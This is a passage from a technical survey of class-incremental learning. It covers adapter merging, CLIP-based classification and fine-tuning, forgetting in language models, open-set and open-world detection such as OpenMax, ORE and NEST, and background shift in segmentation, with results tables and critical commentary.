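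The remaining gaps are uncertain because Jiang and colleagues left RanPAC out of their comparison and their joint training result for ImageNet-A is suspiciously low. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, RanPAC reached 61.8% on that dataset with the same kind of network, seven points above the joint training result that is supposed to be the upper limit. The data splits may differ, but joint training probably overfitted the small number of images. The 2.9-point gap below this weak baseline is therefore a poor measure of how much accuracy is still missing.

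On the other datasets that the two comparisons share, RanPAC remains competitive with methods from 2026. In *Dynamical Adapter Fusion*, Liu and colleagues train an adapter for each step and then merge it into a single one:

merged = β × average of earlier adapters + β × previous merged adapter + (1 − 2β) × new adapter

They calculate β separately for each weight from its Fisher information, the measure of importance used in EWC. A weight that matters for the new classes gets a small β and keeps most of its new value. *From Isolation to Integration*, by the same team (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2026), instead keeps the adapters, merges similar ones into trees and combines the predictions of those most confident about an image.

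| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RanPAC (2023) | 90.6% | 77.9% | 61.8% | 62.0% |
| Merged adapter (2026) | 91.2% | 79.6% | 62.5% | 66.4% |
| Adapter trees (2026) | 90.6% | 80.0% | 64.9% | 66.6% |

Over three years of work, newer methods improved on RanPAC's accuracy by at most 0.6 points on CIFAR-100 and by two to five points on the other datasets. The results for both newer methods come from one team and one class order, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Much of the merged adapter's success comes from starting each new adapter from the average of the earlier ones instead of from random values. On ImageNet-R, this raised final accuracy from 71.5% to 79.6%. With the same starting point, using only the latest adapter without merging gave 77.9%.

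Xu and colleagues argue that the main remaining difficulty is recognising which step an image belongs to. On ImageNet-R in 40 steps, TUNA chose a class from the right step for 75.7% of images and the right class for 75.3%, so about 98% of its mistakes were classes from other steps. But each step has only five of the 200 classes, so 195 of the 199 possible wrong answers, also 98%, belong to other steps. Mistakes unrelated to the steps would therefore produce the same pattern.

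VTAB shows the opposite pattern because it is usually divided so that each step covers a different kind of image. TUNA identified the right step for 98.3% of these images but the right class for only 91.8%, so most of its mistakes were between classes learned in the same step. In both cases, the mistakes seem to depend mainly on which classes look alike. Adding comparisons across steps, as TAILS does, can help when similar classes arrive in different steps, but even a jointly trained network will confuse some of them.

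Separate modules also slow prediction as steps accumulate. Xu and colleagues measured 4.8 milliseconds per ImageNet-R image for SimpleCIL and 145 for TUNA after 40 steps. With TAILS, SimpleCIL took 5.1 milliseconds and came within eight points of TUNA's accuracy.

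## CLIP and language models: naming classes in text

CLIP, a pair of networks that links images with text, can recognise a new class from its name alone, whereas all the classifiers described so far need images of the class first. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet.

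### Class weights from names

One encoder turns an image into a vector, and another turns a text into a vector of the same length. Each training batch contains 32,768 matching image-text pairs, which give about 1.07 billion possible combinations of an image and a text. Training raises the cosine similarity of the matching pairs and lowers the similarity of all the other combinations. Radford and colleagues first trained a model to predict the exact words of each caption, but models learned much more efficiently by matching images with whole texts.

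To build a classifier, a designer puts each class name into a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" and encodes it. The resulting vector replaces the learned weight vector:

logit = scale × cosine of the angle between image vector and text vector

LUCIR's head uses the same formula with weight vectors learned from images. CLIP learns the scale during pretraining, up to a maximum of 100.

Suppose the scale is 10 and each vector has two numbers. The cat phrase gives (1, 0) and the dog phrase gives (0.96, 0.28). A photograph of a dog gives (0.8, 0.6) and a photograph of a sheep gives (0.6, 0.8). To add a sheep class, the designer encodes "a photo of a sheep", which gives (0.28, 0.96).

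| Photograph | Classes on the list | Cat | Dog | Sheep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Cat, dog | 0.20 | 0.80 | – |
| Dog | Cat, dog, sheep | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| Sheep | Cat, dog | 0.12 | 0.88 | – |
| Sheep | Cat, dog, sheep | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.77 |

The new class works immediately, whereas an ordinary network would start with an untrained output for it. The cat and dog vectors stay the same because no training takes place. Removing or renaming a class only requires editing the list.

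Zero-shot classification means recognising classes without training examples of them. On ImageNet, CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard image network, without using any of the 1.28 million images ResNet-50 was trained on.

### What names leave unsolved

Someone still has to supply the list of class names. Before the list included "sheep", the classifier gave the sheep photograph a probability of 0.88 for "dog". Recognising that an image matches none of the listed names is a separate problem.

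Each added name also takes probability from the existing ones. In the example, the dog's probability fell from 0.80 to 0.66. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on CIFAR-100 in *Preventing Zero-Shot Transfer Degradation in Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models*, adding ten names at a time to an unchanged CLIP. Its accuracy averaged 74.5% over the ten steps but ended at 65.9%, and none of this decline was forgetting because the network never changed.

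Two classes are easily confused if their text vectors are close together. In *Compensating Visual Insufficiency with Stratified Language Guidance for Long-Tail Class Incremental Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore add longer descriptions. They first ask a language model for each class's most distinctive visual features. If a class with few images is still too similar to several others, they ask for features that distinguish these classes, and finally for a direct comparison with the most similar one.

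A name is also of little use if CLIP has not learned what it refers to. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, CLIP recognised fewer than 60% of handwritten digits and only 24.3% of aircraft models. For *Learning without Forgetting for Vision-Language Models* (2023), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues collected images of television series released after 2021, the year CLIP appeared. CLIP identified the series in only about 10% of the images. But they had kept only the 100 series, out of about 800, on which CLIP did worst, so this figure doesn't show how well CLIP handles new names in general.

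### Fine-tuning brings forgetting back

The usual remedy for unfamiliar classes is to train CLIP on images of them. This changes the encoders, which produce the vectors for every name. Unlike an ordinary classifier, CLIP can recognize classes that the designer hasn't added yet, and training it on one group of classes can weaken this ability.

Zheng and colleagues trained CLIP on 11 datasets in turn, with 1,201 classes in total, including aircraft, flowers, food and cars. Each test image came with the list of class names for its own dataset, so this was task-incremental learning. The second column of the table gives accuracy on datasets the network had not yet trained on, averaged over the sequence. The third gives final accuracy on all 11.

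| Method | Datasets still to come | All datasets at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged CLIP | 69.4% | 65.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 44.6% | 77.3% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 56.9% | 74.6% |
| iCaRL | 50.4% | 80.1% |
| ZSCL | 68.1% | 83.6% |

CLIP learned the new datasets through fine-tuning, but its accuracy fell by about 25 points on datasets it had not yet been trained on. Accuracy on cars, the tenth dataset, averaged 20.5% before CLIP was trained on it, compared with 64.7% for the unchanged CLIP.

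Zheng and colleagues' method, ZSCL, uses distillation on 100,000 general photographs, which need no labels, and a set of sentences unrelated to them. It compares each photograph with all the sentences, and each sentence with a batch of photographs, and trains the network to keep the original similarities. ZSCL also penalises changes to the weights and averages the weights from different points in training.

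ZSCL takes its targets from the original CLIP. An early version that instead took them from the most recent network, as Learning without Forgetting does, scored about three points lower on datasets it had not yet been trained on and two points lower at the end of training, presumably because errors built up from step to step. The full method is still less accurate than 11 separately fine-tuned copies of CLIP, which averaged 89.2%.

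In class-incremental learning the gains are smaller. The table gives final accuracy on CIFAR-100.

| Method | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged CLIP | 65.9% | 65.7% | 65.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 53.2% | 43.1% | 18.9% |
| iCaRL | 71.0% | 64.6% | 59.1% |
| ZSCL | 73.7% | 69.6% | 67.4% |

With 50 steps, fine-tuning destroyed most of what CLIP could already do, and even ZSCL gained only 1.4 points over leaving the network alone.

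### PROOF: adding projections to a frozen CLIP

Zhou and colleagues freeze both encoders instead. At each step, their method, PROOF, adds two small matrices, called projections, one for image vectors and one for text vectors. It trains them on the new images and 20 exemplars per old class, then freezes them. The projected image vector is the sum of the results from all the steps:

projected vector = P₁z + P₂z + … = (P₁ + P₂ + …)z

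Here z is the original vector and P₁ is the matrix from the first step. The matrices can be added together after training, so the finished network needs only one matrix for images and one for text, however many steps there were.

Freezing PROOF's old projections doesn't keep the old features completely constant, because each new projection adds a term to the sum for old images too. PROOF therefore still depends on its exemplars. DER avoids changing the old features by placing new ones alongside them. PROOF also trains a module that adjusts the image vector using the class names and the average image vector of each class. The final score combines the image's similarities to the names and to the averages.

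The table gives final accuracy when all classes arrive in ten equal steps. Each step adds ten classes for CIFAR-100 and Aircraft, and 20 for the other datasets.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | Aircraft | CUB | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 4.4% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| CLIP with names | 71.4% | 17.2% | 63.1% | 77.2% |
| SimpleCIL (class averages) | 76.6% | 48.1% | 77.5% | 74.5% |
| PROOF | 79.1% | 55.8% | 79.4% | 80.1% |

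Joint training reached 82.4% on CIFAR-100 and 61.1% on Aircraft, about three and five points above PROOF. SimpleCIL, which ignores class names, beat classification by name on three of the four datasets. The exception was ImageNet-R, whose images vary greatly in appearance. CLIP evidently classifies aircraft models much better from photographs than from their names.

Fine-tuning scored only 4.4% on CIFAR-100 here, compared with 53.2% in the ZSCL experiments. The two teams used different pretrained weights and training settings, so the damage from fine-tuning evidently depends heavily on such choices.

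PROOF also loses some zero-shot ability, because its projections suit the classes it has learned. Zhou and colleagues tested a version that adds the original vector back at every step, replacing P₁z with P₁z + z. This version stayed competitive with the unchanged CLIP on classes it had not yet learned, but it recognised the learned classes less well than standard PROOF. Which version is better depends on whether users will need the system to recognise classes it was not trained on.

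### Writing the name instead of choosing it

A generative language model also has an output layer, but its outputs stand for word pieces, such as short words and parts of longer ones. The model writes a name one piece at a time. If it gives "cap" a probability of 0.5, then "yb" 0.9 and then "ara" 0.98, the probability of "capybara" is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.44. With 50,000 pieces there are 125 trillion possible sequences of three, so a new category rarely needs a new output.

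A model that names classes in text can still forget old ones. If every training answer is the name of a new class, the softmax still lowers the probability of the tokens that begin the old names. Those tokens also occur in other text, so training on names can affect more than classification.

Cao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Multi-modal Models are Good Class-Incremental Learners*, limit forgetting by freezing almost all of their system, GMM. An image passes through a frozen encoder, a small trainable layer and a frozen language model. They train the small layer so that the language model answers "This is a photo of" followed by the class name. Since the model might write "fire truck" when the label is "fire engine", GMM then uses CLIP's text encoder to compare the answer with the names of all classes so far and picks the closest. GMM therefore has no growing output layer, but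 it still needs a list of class names.

The table gives final accuracy on TinyImageNet without stored images. The networks first learned 100 classes, then another 100 in a varying number of steps. The "trained head" is an ordinary output layer on the features of GMM's own image encoder.

| Method | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODA-Prompt | 81.4% | 75.3% | 66.3% |
| CLIP with names | 66.4% | 66.4% | 66.4% |
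| Trained head | 65.4% | 58.3% | 49.7% |
| Generative model, no training | 53.7% | 53.7% | 53.7% |
| GMM | 77.0% | 76.5% | 76.0% |

GMM lost only one point when the number of steps rose from five to 20, while the trained head lost almost 16. With stored images, GMM's lead over the trained head after 20 steps shrank from 26 points to 9. This supports Cao and colleagues' view that GMM succeeds largely by avoiding a head biased towards recent classes.

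The comparison with CODA-Prompt is harder to interpret because the two methods use different pretrained networks. Cao and colleagues suspect that CODA-Prompt does better with five steps because its pretraining on ImageNet-21K covered many of the test classes. But the pretraining of GMM's image encoder and language model probably also covered most of these everyday objects.

GMM's advantage was larger when new classes had few images. On a version of MiniImageNet, the networks first learned 60 classes, then 40 more in eight steps, with five images per new class. CODA-Prompt's accuracy fell from 95.4% to 61.1%, and GMM's fell from 89.4% to 75.2%.

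### How much do language models really forget?

Many text classifiers put an ordinary output layer on top of a language model. In *Learn or Recall?*, Zheng, Qiu and Ma (2023) built such a classifier on Pythia-410m, a model with 410 million parameters. They taught it the classes of CLINC150, a collection of requests to a digital assistant, in 15 steps. After plain fine-tuning, it classified 9.3% of requests correctly. When they froze the language model and trained a new output layer on all the classes, accuracy was 91.1%.

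They conclude that the head forgets and the language model hardly does. However, a new head reached almost the same accuracy before the incremental training, so there was little new knowledge in the features to forget. Hess and colleagues raised this objection to similar tests on images. A second dataset, in which the model identifies the relation between two things in a sentence, is more informative because the features did improve: accuracy with a new head rose from 52.2% before training to 77.4% afterwards.

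In these language models, later training had turned the old classes' weight vectors away from their original positions relative to the features. The newest classes did not have longer vectors than the old ones, so a correction based on length, such as weight aligning, would probably help little.

Zheng, Qiu and Ma propose a simple remedy, SEQ*. They fine-tune the whole model briefly on the first step, then freeze both the model and the weight vectors of old classes. When no old data are available, they use a cosine head. On CLINC150, SEQ* with this head reached 76.0%, or 84.5% with outputs reserved for future classes, compared with 47.1% for the best competing method. Freezing alone was not enough, since an ordinary head without cosine similarity reached only 19.1% under the same freezing.

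SEQ* worked less well when topics in different steps overlapped, such as "Sci/Tech" and "Computers & Internet". It reached at most 70.6% on these topics, while a method that replays generated text reached 74.5%. SEQ* freezes the weight vectors of old classes, so they can't adjust when a similar new class is added.

### Knowledge that is hidden but not erased

Language models can also lose access to facts, even when they have no separate classifier. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 updates, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

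To find out whether the model had lost the facts, they briefly retrained it on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. This brought accuracy back to nearly 100% when done after the first 150 updates on the new people, and to 96% when done at the end of that training. The retraining could not have taught the model the tested facts, so the model must have kept them. Hetherington and Seidenberg saw a similar trace of old knowledge in 1989, when their network quickly relearned its sums.

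Preventing the loss was harder than reversing it:

| Protection | Accuracy on the original people |
|---|---|
| None | 11.2% |
| EWC | 13.5% |
| Lower layers frozen | 44.2% |
| 20% of old questions replayed | 76.9% |

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how such facts become hidden. They taught a model two sets of facts, A and B, whose answers came from different parts of the vocabulary. They then trained it on new facts whose answers all came from B's part of the vocabulary. Recall of A collapsed, then partly recovered even though A never reappeared in training, and later declined slowly.

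In their simplified model, the inputs for all facts share a common component. Early updates therefore move the internal vectors of all facts in the same direction, which favours the new answers. At the lowest point of the collapse, the correct answer for most facts in A still had the highest score among the answers in A's part of the vocabulary.

The recovery comes from a normalisation layer, which keeps the length of each internal vector fixed. A large common shift takes up most of that length and leaves little of it for information about individual facts. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with them too, so training reduces it and the old facts become readable again. Smaller changes to individual facts keep accumulating and cause the slow, lasting decline. When the new answers came from the whole vocabulary, the common shift largely cancelled out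 and only the slow decline remained.

### Choosing answers close to the model's own

How much a language model forgets also depends on the answers it trains on. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter model to do mathematics, answer science questions and use software tools. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains on supplied answers, with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct answers. When the two methods reached similar accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning had left older abilities nearly intact, while supervised fine-tuning had reduced them substantially.

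They found that forgetting tracked the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities on the new task have moved from the original ones. Suppose two answers are equally correct and the model originally gives each a probability of 0.5. Moving to 0.6 and 0.4 gives a divergence of 0.02, while moving to 0.99 and 0.01 gives 1.61. Both versions of the model always give a correct answer, but the second has changed much more. Supervised training on only the first answer pushes the model towards the second version.

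The divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in the language models. In the image experiment, the researchers also tried supervised training on the correct labels closest to the network's original outputs, and the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. The choice of answers therefore mattered more than the training algorithm. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also reports that reinforcement learning on science questions caused less forgetting but was slower to learn, and it finds that the divergence alone does not fully predict forgetting. Both studies used models that are small by current standards.

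Reinforcement learning can reward a model for naming a new category only if the model sometimes produces the name. A model that almost never writes the name of a newly described species would first need supervised examples or a prompt containing the name.

### Adding a category in the prompt

With a language model, a user can also describe a new category in the prompt and include a few labelled examples. Someone sorting customer messages might add the category "refund after cancellation" with a one-sentence definition and three typical messages. The model uses this text when it classifies the next message. Its weights don't change, so adding a category can't overwrite anything it learned earlier, and deleting the text removes the category.

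The model can use the category only while its description is in the prompt. The examples also take up space and computation with every message. With 150 categories, five examples of each and 20 word pieces per example, the model must process 15,000 word pieces in addition to the message, unless the system can reuse earlier computation. A system could retrieve only the most relevant categories for each message, but it would fail whenever it left out the right one.

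The model can still confuse similar categories, and results may depend on the wording and order of the examples in the prompt. The examples also help only if the model can already detect the differences they illustrate. If it can't, it needs further training, and the old categories again need protection from forgetting.

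## Open-world detection: noticing that a class is new

Photographing a new class, listing its name and describing it in a prompt all require someone to know that the class is missing. A classifier in use also receives inputs from classes nobody has listed, and an ordinary output layer assigns each of these inputs to a known class. Detecting them would show people which classes to add. Kim and colleagues proved that detection can also help a network identify which training step introduced an input's class.

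### Why softmax cannot reveal an unfamiliar input

Softmax can discard evidence that an image belongs to a new class, because it depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose a network that knows three classes gives one image the logits (5, 1, 0) and another the logits (−5, −9, −10). The second image scores poorly for every class, which might be a sign that it belongs to none of them. But its logits are those of the first image with 10 subtracted from each, so softmax gives the first class a probability of 97.6% for both images.

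Unfamiliar images can also get high logits. In the earlier example with cats, dogs and horses, multiplying the photograph's features by ten, to (20, 10), raises the probability of "cat" from 0.67 to above 0.999, even if no cat in the training data had features nearly that large.

In *Towards Open World Recognition*, Bendale and Boult (2014) use the term open space risk for the share of a class's assigned region that lies far from all its training examples. An open-set recognition system classifies inputs from known classes while keeping this risk low, so that it can reject everything else. Open-world recognition adds two stages, in which people label the rejected inputs and the system then learns the new classes without retraining from scratch.

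Bendale and Boult's system, Nearest Non-Outlier, uses class averages, as iCaRL does, but it can also reject an image. It gives each class a score that falls as the image gets farther from the class's average, and it rejects the image if no score passes a threshold. They prove that a threshold on such scores can reduce open space risk to any chosen level. A very strict threshold would also reject many images of known classes, so the proof doesn't show that the system will be useful.

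### OpenMax: a score for "unknown"

Bendale and Boult (2015) adapted this idea to deep networks in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*. Their method, OpenMax, works with a network that is already trained:

1. For each class, average the logit vectors of the training images that the network classifies correctly.
2. Measure how far each of these images lies from the average, and fit a Weibull distribution, which is suited to extreme values, to the 20 largest distances.
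3. For a new image, take the ten classes with the highest logits and use each class's distribution to estimate the probability that the image is an outlier.
4. Reduce each of these logits in proportion to that probability, with smaller reductions for lower-ranked classes. The total amount removed becomes the logit for "unknown".
5. Apply softmax to all the logits, including the new one. Reject the image if "unknown" wins or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

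OpenMax compares whole logit vectors because related classes tend to have high logits together. A photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the logits of other sharks and large fish. An unrelated image may get a high hammerhead logit without raising the others.

Suppose an image has the logits (5, 1, 0) and an outlier probability of 0.8 for the first class. If we ignore the smaller changes to the other classes, OpenMax reduces the first logit from 5 to 1 and gives "unknown" a logit of 4. The first class's probability falls from 97.6% to 4%, and "unknown" gets 89%.

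Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 50,000 images from 1,000 known ImageNet classes, 15,000 from 360 other classes and 15,000 "fooling" images, artificial patterns designed to get a high score for some class. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with the best threshold, or 4.3% of the total. It was particularly good at detecting fooling images, which made up half of the images it should have rejected, so its advantage on real unknown classes is less clear. It often failed to reject unknown classes that closely resembled known ones, such as another kind of shark.

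### Better classifiers also reject better

Later methods for open-set recognition became more elaborate, but Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found in *Open-Set Recognition* that simply training a better classifier could achieve much of the improvement. They measured rejection by the probability that a random image of a known class scores higher than a random image of an unknown class, so guessing gives 50%. Across several methods and standard datasets, this measure had a correlation of 0.95 with accuracy on the known classes.

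They then trained an ordinary classifier for longer, with stronger image augmentation and label smoothing, and used the highest logit as the score instead of the highest probability. The table compares this with ARPL+CS, a specialised method that generates confusing examples to stand in for unknown classes. The CIFAR-10 networks were trained on six classes and had to reject images from the other four. For TinyImageNet, the split was 20 and 180.

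| Method | Training | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | Original | 67.7% | 57.7% |
| Highest probability | Improved | 90.1% | 82.7% |
| Highest logit | Improved | 93.6% | 83.0% |
| ARPL+CS | Original | 91.0% | 78.2% |
| ARPL+CS | Improved | 93.9% | 82.5% |

With improved training, the simple rule performs about as well as the specialised method. The highest logit works better than the highest probability because unfamiliar images tend to produce smaller features, and softmax discards most of the information about feature size. In the first example above, the highest logits are 5 and −5, so a threshold of 0 would separate the two images. But unfamiliar images don't always produce smaller features, and one with features (20, 10) would pass any reasonable threshold.

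The correlation was weaker when Vaze and colleagues compared different kinds of network on ImageNet: 0.88 when the unknown classes resembled the known ones and 0.63 when they didn't. Rejecting images based on their highest logit was also unreliable, because an image of a similar unknown class outscored an image of a known class in about 27% of pairs.

Label smoothing may still be a poor choice for a classifier that will later gain classes, as the experiments of Mittal and colleagues suggest.

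### ORE: finding unknown objects and learning them later

An object detector draws a box around each object in an image and classifies it. Unknown classes are harder for a detector to handle because its training images already contain many of them. If the labels cover only cars and people, a detector trained on a street scene learns to treat a suitcase in it as background.

Joseph, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Open World Object Detection*, introduced a benchmark for this problem and a detector called ORE. ORE builds on Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that might contain an object of any class and then classifies each region. ORE makes four changes:

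- **Marking likely unknowns.** In each training image, it takes the proposed region that looks most like an object but doesn't overlap a labelled one, and labels it "unknown".
- **Separating classes.** It keeps a prototype for each known class and one for "unknown". An additional loss pulls each object's features towards its own prototype and pushes them at least 10 units away from the others.
- **Measuring energy.** It calculates an energy from the logits and labels an object "unknown" if its energy is more typical of unknown objects than of known ones.
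- **Replaying old examples.** After people label new classes and the detector has trained on them, it trains again on a balanced set with at least 50 stored objects per class.

If an object's features are 2 units from its own prototype and 7 and 12 units from two others, the separation loss is 2 + 3 + 0 = 5. The prototype at 12 units adds nothing because it is already far enough away.

The energy is

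energy = −log(sum of e^logit over all classes)

The energy is −5.02 for the logits (5, 1, 0) and 4.98 for (−5, −9, −10), so it separates the two images that softmax could not. To set the cutoff, Joseph and colleagues used a small validation set to fit one Weibull distribution to the energies of known objects and another to those of unknown objects.

Their benchmark has four steps of 20 classes. The first uses the classes of Pascal VOC, a collection of labelled photographs, and the others use the remaining 60 classes of a larger collection, COCO. At each step, objects from later steps count as unknown. The detector gets the next step's labels whether or not it found those objects, so the benchmark tests detection of new classes separately from learning them. It doesn't test whether the detector's discoveries help people choose what to label.

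The table gives mean average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. The first three columns of results are from the second step.

| Method | Old 20 classes | New 20 classes | Unknown objects given a known label | All 80 classes, final step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 4.1% | 25.7% | 12,291 | 5.0% |
| Faster R-CNN with replay | 51.1% | 23.8% | 12,497 | 25.3% |
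| ORE | 52.4% | 25.6% | 7,772 | 26.7% |

Replay provides nearly all of ORE's protection against forgetting. Storing as few as ten objects per class kept its precision on the old classes at 46.8%. ORE's other parts mainly reduce the number of unknown objects mistaken for known ones. In the first step, the full method made 8,234 of these mistakes, compared with 9,011 without the separation loss and 12,064 without the energy test. A simple threshold on the highest softmax probability gave about 11,800. ORE still made understandable mistakes, such as labelling a giraffe "horse" before it had learned giraffes.

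### Did ORE really work without labels for unknown objects?

The energy test contributes the most, but it is also the part that uses labelled unknown objects, which a detector in use wouldn't have. In *Revisiting Open World Object Detection*, Zhao, Qiao and colleagues (2022) argue that this breaks the rules of the problem. They also point out that the test data contain near-duplicate images, and that Pascal VOC has labels for only 20 classes, so a detector can lose points for correctly finding an object that nobody labelled.

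They built a benchmark from COCO alone and tested ORE with and without the energy test. With 20 known classes, ORE placed a box on about 20% of unknown objects in both cases. It labelled 38% of these "unknown" with the test and 17% without it. Its unknown recall, the share of all unknown objects that it found and labelled "unknown", was therefore 7.8% with the test and 3.5% without. The leaked labels more than doubled unknown recall, but even with them ORE missed over 90% of unknown objects.

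*Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) also compared ORE with other detectors on a different benchmark and found only a limited improvement in how ORE handled unknown objects.

Unknown recall doesn't penalize false alarms, which researchers can't count fairly because many objects in the test images have no labels. A detector could get almost perfect recall by labelling a dense grid of boxes "unknown", so *Knowing the Unknown* (2026) limits each detector to 100 boxes per image.

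### Current detectors and the objects they discard

*NEST* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results so far on ORE's benchmark under this limit. The table compares its detector with RandBox, which it builds on, and with two other recent methods, OrthogonalDet and OWOBJ (combined with an earlier detector, PROB). The first three columns of results give unknown recall, and the last gives mean average precision after the final step.

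| Method | 20 known classes | 40 known classes | 60 known classes | All 80 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandBox (2023) | 10.6% | 6.3% | 7.8% | 35.4% |
| OrthogonalDet (2024) | 24.6% | 26.3% | 29.1% | 37.9% |
| PROB with OWOBJ (2025) | 23.6% | 23.8% | 25.1% | 32.0% |
| NEST (2026) | 43.5% | 31.0% | 36.4% | 37.9% |

Zhang and colleagues also traced each of the 15,704 unknown objects in the first step. A detector with outputs only for the 20 known classes placed boxes on 67.3% of them and gave every boxed object a known label. For example, it labelled 66% of trucks "car".

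They then added an output for anything outside the known classes, including background. Almost all of the unknown objects now got the correct label, but the detector found only 0.5% of them. It keeps only the 100 boxes with the highest scores, and patches of background scored higher than unknown objects, probably because background looks like none of the known classes, while an unknown zebra looks rather like a horse.

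Reversing the ranking, so that boxes less confidently classed as "not known" came first, raised unknown recall to 37.6%. NEST instead trains a small module to predict how closely a box fits an object, whatever its class. The module learns from known objects and ignores training boxes that barely overlap one, since these might contain an unlabelled object. NEST raised recall to 43.5%, so most of the improvement comes from no longer ranking background boxes first.

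Part of NEST's lead comes from using more of its 100 boxes for unknown objects. On a version of the benchmark with randomly ordered classes, Zhang and colleagues limited NEST to as many "unknown" boxes as OrthogonalDet used, about 12 per image. With 20 known classes, this limit reduced the share of unknown objects NEST found from 42.5% to 20.7%, compared with 14.4% for OrthogonalDet.

NEST also assigns each unknown object it detects to a broader group, such as "animal" or "furniture", which could help a person sort the objects before labelling them. With 60 known classes in random order, it detected and correctly grouped 26.7% of all unknown objects.

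### When yesterday's background becomes today's class

Image segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, with "background" for pixels outside the listed classes. The meaning of "background" therefore changes whenever the list grows. Suppose a network knows cats and now learns sheep from images in which only sheep have labels. This creates two problems:

- The new labels mark any cat in these images as background, so ordinary training teaches the network to stop recognising cats.
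- The old network classifies sheep as background, so distillation teaches the new network the wrong answer for the class it is trying to learn.

Cermelli, Mancini and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling the Background for Incremental Learning in Semantic Segmentation*, call this background shift. Their method, MiB, changes both the classification loss and the distillation loss. When a pixel's new label is "background", the classification loss uses the combined probability of background and all the old classes. The distillation loss compares the old network's background probability with the new network's combined probability for background and all the new classes.

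The table shows the effect on two pixels. The old network gives the sheep pixel a probability of 0.9 for background and 0.1 for cat.

| Pixel | Background | Cat (old) | Sheep (new) | Loss | Ordinary | MiB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, labelled "background" | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | Classification | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| Sheep | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 | Distillation | 1.03 | 0.33 |

The new network classifies both pixels correctly, but the ordinary losses penalise it heavily. With MiB, the loss for the cat pixel is small, and the loss for the sheep pixel is the lowest possible for those targets. The changed classification loss no longer discourages the network from labelling real background as "cat", so distillation has to prevent this.

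MiB also starts each new class with the background's weights instead of random ones, and lowers the biases so that background and the new classes split the old background probability equally. If sheep is the only new class and the old network gave a sheep pixel a 0.9 probability of being background, the new network starts with 0.45 for background and 0.45 for sheep.

Cermelli and colleagues trained a network on 15 Pascal VOC classes and then added five more, either together or one at a time, without storing old images. The table gives the average overlap between predicted and true regions after all five were added.

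| Method | Old classes, five added together | New classes, five added together | Old classes, one at a time | New classes, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 2.1% | 33.1% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 24.3% | 35.5% | 0.3% | 4.3% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 58.9% | 36.6% | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| MiB | 75.5% | 49.4% | 35.1% | 13.5% |
| Joint training | 79.1% | 72.6% | 79.1% | 72.6% |

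MiB came within four points of joint training on the old classes when the new classes arrived together. When the new classes arrived one at a time, MiB did far better than the other methods, but its overlap was less than half that of joint training.

Cermelli and colleagues also added MiB's changes to Learning without Forgetting one by one. When each step added a single class, the new classification loss raised the overlap on old classes from 1.0% to 12.0%, and the new distillation loss then raised it to 34.8%. Neither loss helped much with the new classes, but starting their weights from the background's raised the overlap on them from 4.5% to 13.5%.

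MiB first learned 100 of the 150 classes in the ADE20K dataset. Its average overlap over all classes was 34.6% when it learned the other 50 together and 25.9% when it learned them ten at a time. Joint training reached 38.9%.
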